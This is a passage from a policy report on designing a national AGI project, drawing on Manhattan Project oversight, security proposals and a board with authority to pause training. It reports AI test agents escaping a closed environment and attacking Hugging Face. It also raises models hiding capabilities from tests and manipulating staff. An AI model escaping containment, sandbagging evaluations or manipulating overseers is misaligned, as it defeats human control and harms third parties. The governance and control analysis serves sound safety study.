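| Military Liaison Committee | Receive full information on military matters and take complaints to the service secretaries, who could appeal to the president | No |
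| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | See the commission's work, summon witnesses and propose laws | Only if Congress passed a law |
| Courts | Review whether the commission had acted lawfully | Only if it had broken the law |

The decision whether to build a hydrogen bomb tested these powers in the autumn of 1949. The General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, advised against a crash programme, and three of the five commissioners were also opposed. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Szilard's petition had not reached Truman, but the law ensured that these expert objections did, while leaving the decision to him. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

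Congress placed fewer limits on how the president used atomic weapons than on who made them. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the law settles who may make and hold the weapons but contains no rule about using them. The rule on custody was also flexible, and from Eisenhower's presidency onwards the armed forces held nearly the whole stockpile. A similar law for AI could specify in detail who may train a model and still leave an official free to use it against political opponents.

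### The Joint Committee and restricted data

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gave Congress much of what Engel had lacked. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of either group from the same party. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and it could demand testimony and documents. The committee's *Membership, Publications, and Other Pertinent Information* (1974) notes that no other joint committee had authority to receive bills and recommend them to Congress. It usually sent identical bills to both houses at once, so one group of specialists guided atomic legislation through both.

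The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gained more power after Congress rewrote the Act in 1954. The commission had to submit many decisions to it and wait 30 or 45 days before they took effect, although the committee could waive much of this. From 1963 the committee also reviewed the commission's entire budget, which Congress had to authorize in advance. Agreements to share atomic technology with military allies had to wait 60 days, during which Congress could block them by a resolution of both houses that the president could not veto. A new project could not give Congress that last power, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn executive decisions only by passing a law and presenting it to the president.

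A committee can be well informed without being cautious. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy said that overseeing the commission partly meant making sure that "adequate progress is being made", and it listed the hydrogen bomb among the projects it had expedited and supported. Its members specialized in atomic energy and could become advocates for it. They also did much of their work in secret, so other members of Congress could not always examine the reasons for the bills they had to vote on. The committee, which lasted until 1977, dealt well with the ignorance of 1944, but no one had given it the separate task of asking whether the work should continue.

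The Atomic Energy Act gave the secrecy a new legal basis. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided it could safely publish. Such data was secret from the moment it existed, whereas information usually becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The Act's wording covered even a private scientist's own discovery. Anyone who passed on restricted data intending to injure the United States could be sentenced to death. Contractors had to agree that no employee would see the data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had examined that person's character, associations and loyalty.

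A category like this protects methods as well as finished weapons, and some people might want that protection for AI. It also lets the agency in charge of the project decide what outside critics may discuss. Another clause allowed later budget laws to set aside money that the commission could spend secretly, with its own certificate as the only account.

### How Britain lost its share

British scientists had done much of the early work showing that a bomb was feasible, but by 1943 the Americans had the money and the factories and had cut back the exchange of information. The State Department's *List of papers* records several messages from Winston Churchill that February asking for cooperation to resume. In August he and Roosevelt signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). They promised not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give information to third parties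 unless both agreed.

On paper, the consent clause gave Britain a veto over the most important decision the project would produce, but the rest of the agreement was less generous. Britain accepted whatever terms the American president considered fair for any postwar commercial advantages. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme and allocate scarce materials. Scientists working on the same problem in the two countries would exchange information fully. But the countries would share information about building and running large plants, which Britain would most need if it had to continue alone, only under special arrangements that the committee approved.

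In July 1945 Britain consented under the Quebec Agreement to the use of the bomb on Japan, largely as a formality. A year later the agreement proved to have little force. Roosevelt had signed it on his own authority, without the Senate, and most members of Congress did not know about it. The Atomic Energy Act gave legal effect only to treaties that the Senate had approved and to agreements that Congress would approve later. It also barred the Atomic Energy Commission from supplying fissionable material to any foreign government, and prohibited exchanges about industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Its definition of restricted data made no exception for Britain or Canada.

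According to Churchill, McMahon told him in 1952 that Congress would not have passed the Act if it had known about the Quebec Agreement. This may have been politeness, since senior senators who learned of the agreement's consent clause in 1947 were appalled that another country had a say over American weapons. Britain gave up the clause in January 1948 in return for a limited exchange of information. Either way, Congress had no chance to make the agreement binding because it was kept secret.

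The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested the weapon off the coast of Western Australia in October 1952. Its first successful hydrogen bomb test followed in 1957. American opinion had begun to change by then, partly because the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite that October. In 1958 Congress amended the law to allow wider exchange with military allies, and Britain and the United States signed a mutual defence agreement that July. The amendment reserved the most sensitive information about weapons for allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, and only Britain met that condition.

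Britain regained its partnership by building the weapons that the United States had refused to share. British ministers also wanted a bomb for prestige and independence, and might have built one whatever Congress did, but the cut-off removed their main alternative. A country that joins a national AI project relying on an executive promise would run the same risk. If it has no copy of the weights, no data centres of its own and no treaty, a new legislature can end its share in the project by passing a law written for another purpose.

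### Spies and the Soviet bomb

Groves tried to keep the project secret through compartmentalization, telling each person only what the job required. Guards, fences and censors separated the residents of Los Alamos from the outside, and the site did not appear on maps. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts the project's peak workforce at nearly 129,000. Most of these workers learned what they had been making only when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

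Secrecy kept members of Congress out more successfully than it kept out Soviet intelligence, which obtained the design of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets' best source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British mission. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also passed on information. Compartments offered little protection against Fuchs because his work required him to know how the bomb functioned. In February 1945, while Patterson was deciding whether Engel could see what the roads had cost, Fuchs met a Soviet courier in Massachusetts and gave him a report on the weapon.

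The project also misjudged its rivals. American leaders started it because they feared a German bomb. The German effort had foundered by mid-1942, according to the notes in Atomic Archive's official history, but the Americans did not know this until a special intelligence mission followed the Allied armies into Europe. By the end of 1944 the mission had found strong evidence that Germany had no bomb. Work continued without a pause, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for that reason. No person or committee was responsible for considering whether the project should change once the reason for starting it had disappeared.

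The United States offered to give up its monopoly, on conditions. In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Oppenheimer largely wrote, proposed an international authority to own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, from mining onwards. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* explains that the Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first, and rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in the American advantage. The article compares the Soviet rejection with China's recent response to American calls for an AI slowdown.

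Historians disagree about whether any version of the offer could have succeeded. Stalin was already building a bomb and may never have accepted inspectors. But the United States made the offer when it was the only country with the bomb, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while still behind.

The Soviet Union tested its own bomb, which closely followed the stolen American design, in August 1949, four years after the first American test. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two, so perfect security would have lengthened the American monopoly without making it permanent. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb was possible. Truman ordered the development of the hydrogen bomb five months after the Soviet test, and within a few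 years both countries had weapons hundreds of times as powerful as the first ones.

### Where the analogy fails

American officials still use the atomic programme as a model. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* defends the comparison, arguing that the Army supported the scientists by building and guarding the secret towns and organizing supplies, and that it could play a similar part for AI.

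Atomic technology and AI began differently, though, and an article in Mint calls this the most crucial fact about them. The American government initiated and oversaw the whole atomic enterprise, then controlled the technology at home, whereas private companies did the research on AI, own the results and sell them to the public. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, concludes that it is too late for governments to monopolize control of AI development.

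Companies were also important in the 1940s, and Patterson told Engel that some of the country's most capable industrial firms were in charge of the work. But these firms were contractors such as DuPont, which ran government-owned plants for a purpose the government had chosen. An article in the South China Morning Post describes Washington, once the owner, as a tenant in AI. A government that founded a national AI project now would have to buy, compel or persuade companies that already have investors, customers and plans. Groves did not have this problem, because the atomic industry did not exist until he built it.

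Gibbons, a political scientist writing in War on the Rocks, focuses on who makes the dangerous decisions and how safely they keep the technology. The American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a powerful model. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while an AI executive answers mainly to investors. This supports public control over releases, though not necessarily a single project. A national project would put the decision under an elected president, but if it had only the oversight the Manhattan Project had in 1944, there would be few other checks.

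The second difference is commercial. Nuclear-armed states try to keep their weapons in their custody and prevent them from going off by accident, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely as they can. Gibbons doubts that anyone could now guard AI models as closely as warheads, which can be stolen but can't escape on their own. She cites an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

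Staffing would be another problem. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers come originally from China, and many might fail or refuse background checks. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told the magazine that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND Corporation's study of how to protect model weights, answered that the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups with direct access to the weights. He was less optimistic about models in public use, because no method yet reliably prevents customers from extracting information about a model through its answers.

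An article in Lawfare makes a more basic objection. It rejects the idea that AGI will bring a decisive strategic advantage simply by existing, which it calls a dangerous inheritance from the Manhattan Project. It argues that AGI is likely to resemble a general-purpose technology, useful in many parts of the economy. If so, a country would gain more from spreading AI through its industries than from reaching AGI a few months early, and a closed project would sacrifice the larger benefit for the smaller one. The objection is weaker if AI begins to improve itself quickly, since even a short lead could then grow. Roosevelt's advisers knew they were building a bomb and could roughly estimate its explosive power, but the founders of an AI project would have to choose its design before they knew whether AI would improve itself this way.

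## Proposals for an American project since 2024

American proposals for a national AI project since 2024 have mainly aimed to reach advanced AI before China does, to spread AI's benefits through society, or to take control of AI away from private owners. A proposal's aim largely determines which design choices it covers in detail and which it barely addresses.

### Racing China

The shortest proposal is the official one, from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations between the two countries. In the first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024, the commission urged Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task.

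According to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, the commission proposed two main measures. Multiyear contracting authority would let the executive branch commit money to AI, cloud and data-centre companies for years ahead. A "DX rating" from the Pentagon would give the project's orders the highest defence priority, so suppliers would have to fill them before others. Both measures would speed up the work without giving anyone the power to slow it down. Congress could adopt both without deciding who would command the project, how it would guard its model weights or what obligations it would have to anyone else.

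Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already described such a project in June 2024, in the chapter of *Situational Awareness* titled "IV. The Project". He predicted that some form of government AGI project would be running by 2027 or 2028, and expected the government to act as abruptly as it had over Covid in March 2020. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. The government wouldn't have to own the companies. Their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's, perhaps through a joint venture. Aschenbrenner notes that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to hold a finished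 one.

Aschenbrenner opposes giving a chief executive sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, because he thinks that person could overthrow the government. He would rather rely on the safeguards that already restrain the armed forces, such as courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders. He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, because Congress knew so little about the Manhattan Project. But he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

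Aschenbrenner's own reasoning makes this gap serious. He observes in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would not need help from the laboratory's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president could likewise stop needing generals. They can block an illegal order only if it can't be carried out without them, so the institutions Aschenbrenner trusts could lose much of their power as the project succeeded.

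He also proposes that close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea pool their resources with the United States under something like the Quebec Agreement. Other countries would receive peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence offensively against them, provided they did not build their own. The Quebec Agreement is a flawed model because it did not bind Congress.

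*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes Aschenbrenner's claim that he is only describing what will happen. It argues that treating AI as a matter of national defence makes the dangerous race he predicts more likely. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives this some support by crediting him with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, though an influential forecast can still be correct. The forecast's timing is a separate weakness. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the assumptions behind AGI by 2027, and late in 2026 the laboratories were still separate companies under a voluntary accord.

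Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people about how an American national AI project could work. They suggest that the Department of Energy own the project because it has experience with infrastructure, security and nonproliferation. Most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run the project well from day to day.

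Harris and Harris propose more oversight than Aschenbrenner does. Several leaders, responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI, would have to approve the riskiest training runs. An official with technical expertise would assess the risk of losing control and report directly to the project's leadership. Overseers would speak to researchers without going through managers, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. The project would also need a way to halt if it found a serious security breach, evidence that it could not control the AI, or signs that oversight was failing. Harris and Harris leave open how many people must approve a major decision, which decisions count as major and who could remove a compromised leader. The leaders who approve training runs would all belong to the project, so it is also unclear whether anyone outside could force it to stop.

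Harris and Harris recognize that security conflicts with these checks, because protecting the project means keeping the group in control small. If the project succeeds, what they fear most is a small group controlling superintelligence. Several of their recommendations would also loosen existing rules. The president would exempt secure AI sites from environmental review, Congress would limit lawsuits that could delay construction, and an executive order would let laboratories dismiss employees who fail background checks.

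Harris and Harris think the project's first priority should be a substantial lead over China. They would secure American research before speeding it up, since otherwise each advance might help China as much as the United States. They would also work to delay China's progress, though they have redacted most of the details. Their own evidence shows how risky this could be. They report that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months, and that China would know about a large American project from the start because its energy use would be impossible to hide. If the United States sabotaged Chinese data centres, China would have a reason to attack American ones. Harris and Harris answer that private laboratories approaching superintelligence would face sabotage anyway. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that a campaign of sabotage would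 make the United States safer.

### What high security would require

Security is the strongest reason for the government to be involved. People who don't want to race China can accept it too, because anyone worried about terrorists or dictators getting dangerous AI wants the model weights guarded. On the RAND Corporation's five-level security scale, level 4 (SL4) should stop most standard operations by the leading state intelligence agencies, and level 5 (SL5) should stop their top-priority ones.

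A foreign intelligence agency may have more than 1,000 specialists, according to AI Frontiers. While hackers attack an AI company's network, others can recruit its employees, tamper with hardware before delivery or study a building's electricity use for clues about the model inside. A company struggles to defend itself because some of these methods are secret and it lacks the government's intelligence about them. It also can't investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, or threaten a foreign state with retaliation. Competition gives it a reason to neglect security too, since strict measures slow its research while competitors carry on.

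SL5 would need facilities like those where the American government handles its most secret information. These have thick walls, armed guards and computers with no outside connection, and phones are not allowed. Model developers would also need to check that nobody had tampered with their hardware. One expert told Harris and Harris that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres, because shielding against leaked electromagnetic signals and sound has to be part of a building's design. The expert thought even SL4 would take 18 months to two years to put in place. The researchers would have to move too, preferably far from any city, because spies can hide listening equipment more easily among ordinary urban activity.

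Harris and Harris think gas turbines could supply the project's computing site with three to five gigawatts within a few years if the government set aside concerns about carbon emissions. That is enough electricity for two to three million American homes, or for about two million H100s, a widely used AI chip. They would keep all the chips in one region because intelligence specialists told them cables between distant sites would be too vulnerable.

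The supply chain is harder to secure than the site. Most of the substations that power such data centres contain Chinese parts, and one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the small controllers that supervise servers even when the servers are switched off. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed protection was to control every component from mine to installation. Moving that much production to the United States or its allies would take years.

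The number of people who would need clearance depends on how widely the strict rules apply. If SL5 rules cover only people with direct access to the weights, as Sella Nevo of RAND expects, the number might be roughly the size of Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred researchers. But Harris and Harris want to clear everyone on the project, since a researcher could pass on a method worth billions of dollars in a ten-minute conversation. Engineers, guards and maintenance staff would add to the total. A plausible guess is several hundred people under the strictest rules and thousands more under lighter ones, which would still be far fewer than the atomic project employed.

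Harris and Harris want scrutiny to continue after clearance, with investigators examining family locations and travel histories, monitoring employees' communications and reviewing their personal phones and laptops. After Edward Snowden leaked secrets from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency began requiring two people to approve certain sensitive tasks. Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that trusted insiders could be a threat. Harris and Harris think the ordinary process for top-secret clearance is too slow and misses useful information, so they would build a better one. They would also expand a programme that helps national laboratories employ foreign scientists.

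These requirements make a good case for government help, but a weaker one for a single project, since the government could protect several companies, as Hadshar suggested. Harris and Harris want the NSA to work directly with all the frontier laboratories, whether or not a national project follows. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, including the claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory, and readers cannot check the redacted passages.

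### The Apollo alternative

Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, also want the United States to lead in AGI, but they think a secret crash programme is the wrong approach. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they favour the Apollo programme as a model. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 per cent of American output a year, equal to about $100 billion today, but Apollo was a public, civilian programme whose technologies had both civilian and military uses.

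Much of their argument is about trust. They say nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet the public came to fear it, partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons. A secret military AGI project might give AI the same reputation. They also doubt the United States would win a race that depended on building data centres and power stations. China plans to build 150 reactors between 2020 and 2035 and, they say, is adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

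The Apollo model gives the project a much wider scope. The government would fund particular uses of AI in education, health care and cyber defence, and set up advisers for small businesses, similar to the agricultural extension offices that bring research to farmers. It would pay for other technical approaches to AGI in case China found one that worked better. It would also build power stations, collect data on how experts solve problems, and fund research on safety and on protecting models from theft. Diplomats would present the programme as peaceful science so that China had less reason to respond with a military programme.

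Private companies would continue to develop and sell AI. The government would choose what to fund but not what anyone may build, so the programme barely counts as a national AI project. This lack of control is also its main weakness. Chessen and Martell call for rigorous testing, but they don't give anyone the authority to stop a dangerous training run, and their proposal wouldn't reduce the pressure on companies to race one another. They argue that AI research has already spread too widely for anyone to restrict it. That may be true of published methods, but the argument is less persuasive for models that need chips and electricity on a scale only a few organizations can afford.

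Apollo was also a race, and President Kennedy chose the Moon partly because he thought Americans could get there before the Soviet Union. Neither side had much to fear from losing, because a Moon landing gave the winner no power over the loser. If a lead in AI did give such power, an open programme would do little to restrain whoever held it.

### Ending private control

Spencer Ackerman, who writes about national security, argued for state ownership in a column of 30 October 2026, which some readers took as a proposal to bail out the companies' owners. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) explained that the owners should get nothing, whereas France compensated owners when it nationalized their companies in the 1980s. He sees the takeover as a question of sovereignty and wants to use the Defense Production Act to carry it out, though the Constitution requires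 compensation when the government takes property.

Ackerman cites as evidence a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October. By his account, regulators would block a model's release if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. He says that Anthropic therefore thinks a model should be permitted to do anything less harmful. This is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. His better point is that outsiders cannot tell whether a laboratory that warns of extinction is building something that could cause it or exaggerating to attract investors.

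Confiscation might not address Ackerman's concerns. He objects both to the companies' owners and to AI becoming part of the national security state. The Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, who also commands that state. Unless Congress created an independent owner, a seizure under the Act would transfer the technology from its current owners to officials who control the military, prisons and police.

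Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, had earlier made a milder case for "public AI", in which the government would build and run its own computing capacity and models, and private companies could continue alongside it. Officials would depend less on those companies, but public AI alone would not stop a private developer from doing something dangerous.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed joint ownership of AI companies through the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Companies that earn at least $200 million a year from AI would pay a one-time tax of half their equity, in shares. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* puts the fund's value at about $7 trillion. An annual dividend of 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. The fund could also pay for housing and other public needs, according to Roll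 Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

The bill would give the public control as well as money. The government would receive voting shares and seats on company boards. Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check* describes a seven-member commission that would manage the fund and could block decisions it thought would harm the public. Its members would have to sell their own holdings in the companies. TAG24 gives the bill virtually no chance of passing. It also notes that Norway's wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits its stake in any public company to 10 per cent.

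Critics object to both the principle and the incentives. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) rejects Sanders's claim that the public has a right to the companies because their models learned from humanity's collective work, on the grounds that influencing an invention does not make someone its owner. The incentives are a more practical problem. If the commission blocked a profitable but dangerous model, every American's dividend might fall, so voters would have a reason to oppose caution.

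Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would accept small, non-voting public stakes held in a separate fund. According to a PYMNTS.com summary of his article, he wants strong barriers between the fund and government regulators because a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once might protect the companies from competition or safety rules. His design would remove much of the conflict of interest in Sanders's bill, but it would also give up the control that Sanders and Ackerman want.

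Some industry leaders have also discussed nationalization. In March 2026 Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military, warned that companies would provoke nationalization if they destroyed white-collar jobs while refusing to work with the armed forces. Elon Musk replied "good point". That month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he had long thought it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely on the current path, as Futurism reported. He was not offering OpenAI to the government, and he did not say how such a project should work.

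Karp was more suspicious by September. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted government involvement to protect them from legal liability, including for copyright infringement, and to steady their finances. The article adds that neither Altman nor Amodei was asking for nationalization. Karp has interests of his own, since his company benefits from close ties between technology firms and the military. But he points to a real danger in designing a public project. A government that took over the companies could also take over their losses and lawsuits, which is the bailout that Ackerman wants to avoid.

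### How the aim affects the design

Each aim gives founders reason to set the six variables differently. The table shows the settings they would choose if they pursued only one of the three aims, though no proposal fits its column exactly.

| Variable | Winning a race | Civil benefit | Ending private power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One merged project at the frontier | Many uses and lines of research, with companies still competing | Control over what existing companies build and release |
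| Oversight | A few cleared officials who can decide quickly | Public reports and independent researchers | Public representatives who can overrule managers |
| Legal limits | Exemptions from rules that cause delay | Ordinary law and common federal standards | Laws that transfer control and prevent officials from abusing it |
| Sharing obligations | Access for allies who contribute chips or expertise | Access for schools, businesses and scientists | Dividends and votes for citizens |
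| Security | Protection against state attack, with extensive secrecy | Strict protection for weights, with openness elsewhere | Protection that still lets the public inspect its property |
| International context | A rival to stay ahead of | Diplomacy to avoid a military race | Mostly a domestic concern |

Founders may want all three results, but they would have to decide which takes priority when two conflict. If safety tests gave an ambiguous warning while China seemed to be catching up, a project founded to win would have a reason to continue. A project founded to spread benefits could pause more easily, though companies outside it might continue. A publicly owned company could pause if its directors were willing to explain why the dividend was smaller.

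Some safeguards in the race proposals, such as Aschenbrenner's Senate hearings and the Harris brothers' approvals for risky training runs, conflict with the projects' main aim because they take time. Hurried officials would be tempted to drop them first. The Harris brothers say founders must set up such checks well before anyone needs them. Congress could make the checks harder to abandon by writing them into the law that creates the project and making its funding depend on them.

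## A board that can stop the work, in Hastings-Woodhouse's design

The proposals for racing China leave it unclear who outside the project could stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse gives that power to a board. She assumes that the American government has already centralized AGI development, takes no position on whether it should have, and asks how to make such a project less dangerous. She proposes seven safety features: channels for passing warnings upwards, rules for pausing, a board with binding authority, audit and risk monitoring, a geopolitics division, a project to develop verification technology, and a plan for research done by AI systems.

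Her evidence comes from interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and from precedents in fields such as nuclear regulation, intelligence, aviation and car manufacturing. She reports no test of the features in an AI project. The precedents show that similar features have worked elsewhere, usually against dangers that people understood better than they now understand those of advanced AI.

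### From a warning to a pause

To see how the features would work together, suppose an engineer testing a half-trained model finds that it could guide an amateur through making and releasing a biological weapon.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, technical teams would report to the leadership regularly, perhaps every quarter, as well as each time the model's effective computing power had grown by a set factor and whenever a model showed a capability on a list agreed in advance. The factor determines how often the leadership hears about a growing model. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework required tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If used for reporting, those factors would produce six, three and two reports respectively over a hundredfold increase.

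The engineer's discovery would set off the capability trigger if the list named both the capability and the test that detects it. Hastings-Woodhouse found no existing rule specific enough. President Biden's 2023 order made companies disclose their test results but did not specify which tests to run. xAI had named its tests but had not decided which scores would require a response. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the threshold for reporting to be well below the threshold for pausing, so that the leadership learns of a dangerous capability while it is still developing. Many current tests measure skills far short of the dangerous level, so the project would also have to develop harder and more expensive ones.

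A reporting rule also works only if somebody notices the problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing (Fortune, 2026). A duty to report would not have helped OpenAI's leadership during those days, because its staff did not yet know there was anything to report.

The engineer's report would go to the board, to chosen officials in the executive branch, to the audit team and to the risk monitors. For urgent cases, Hastings-Woodhouse would adapt CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to warn the president and other senior officials of imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any government official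 could write a message, and the NSA sent it automatically to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. The State Department runs exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. The AGI project's version would let contractors write messages too, and the project would hold similar drills.

Sending the message through the NSA would bypass the managers, which might have helped the scientists whose petition General Groves held back in 1945. But the NSA could then withhold a message itself, so the rules would have to prevent that. Speed might matter less than it does for military intelligence. A report of a missile launch needs little interpretation, but the president might need hours of expert argument to understand a disputed test result.

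Meanwhile, the engineer could stop the training run. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could do this through a single contact person. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and have no dealings with the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour the engineer might have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams. If they found the concern credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

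Toyota gives similar authority to its assembly workers, any of whom can pull a cord that stops production. Airlines began training junior crew members to challenge their captains after several fatal accidents in the 1970s. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that a saboteur in an AGI project could invent a danger, and she considers letting staff only request a pause. She thinks it is more cautious to let them stop work immediately, because nobody can rule out a danger that develops within hours. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage a saboteur could do.

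The president could also order an immediate halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. The data centre would have no outside connection, so nobody could switch it off remotely and the president would have to act through the same contact person. If lower levels could not resolve the matter, only the board could decide to restart the run.

### How the board decides

Before training resumed, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that continuing would not create an intolerable risk. If the team could not show this, the work would stay stopped, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. In the invented case, the team might retrain the model and repeat the test. It would then have to show that the model had lost the ability, and had not recognized the test and hidden what it could do.

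The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power reactors, expects designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody has an established way to calculate such a figure for an AI model. The risk monitors would still have to estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe and give their estimates to the board. Estimating risk would be their only job, so they would not be judging their own plans. The audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for faults in the rules.

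The board would also vote at routine checkpoints: before and after the first stage of training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model gained access to more systems, data or computing power. These decisions would need a supermajority, while a simple majority could approve less risky steps, such as a new test. Hastings-Woodhouse does not say how large the supermajority should be. If it were two-thirds, a board of five would need four votes, and any two members could delay the project.

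She is also unclear about how to handle small alarms. She would like lower levels to settle concerns where they can, but also wants the board to see a safety case before training resumes. Founders would have to decide which pauses could end without a vote. A board that had to vote on every false alarm might delay the project for little reason, or start approving requests out of habit.

Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. She therefore expects pauses, and accepts that her rules would delay AGI until the science improved. This makes the design least attractive to founders who want to win a race, and they may be the most likely to start a national project.

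### Where its authority comes from

The board's authority would come from an act of Congress. If the president created it by executive order, the same president could abolish it as soon as it refused a training run. A president may also never sign the order. In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign one on AI oversight when David Sacks called him to object, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls, according to Fortune (2026). JBizNews' *Trump Pulls AI Oversight Order at the Last Minute* reports that Trump said he pulled the order because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

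A statute is harder to undo, and it could also give the board the same access to data centres, staff and information that on-site contractors have. Congress has so far legislated for something weaker. The law summarized in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) set up a committee under the secretary of defense to develop policy, analyse risks and report to Congress.

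Hastings-Woodhouse models the board's appointments on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The president nominates the DNFSB's five members, all civilian experts, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may come from one party. She wants technical experts to be full members whose votes bind the project, unlike the scientists who advised Stimson's committee in 1945. She suggests looking for members in research groups independent of the AI companies, at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and among people who test defence technology.

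Expertise in AI risk is harder to recognize than expertise in nuclear safety. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how they saw the risk. She concludes that a record of publications in machine learning is not enough to qualify someone for the board. But choosing members for their knowledge of catastrophic risk could fill the board with people who already expect a catastrophe, and supporters of faster development could fairly call it biased. Including specialists in defence testing might reduce that problem.

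The board would decide whether it was safe to train a larger model or use one for particular kinds of research. It would not decide how the government used the finished model against rivals or in diplomacy. This limits the board's own power, but a model that is safe to train can still help officials seize power. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentrated power largely outside the scope of her paper, so her board offers little protection against the danger that most worried Davidson and Hadshar.

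### Dissent in classified work

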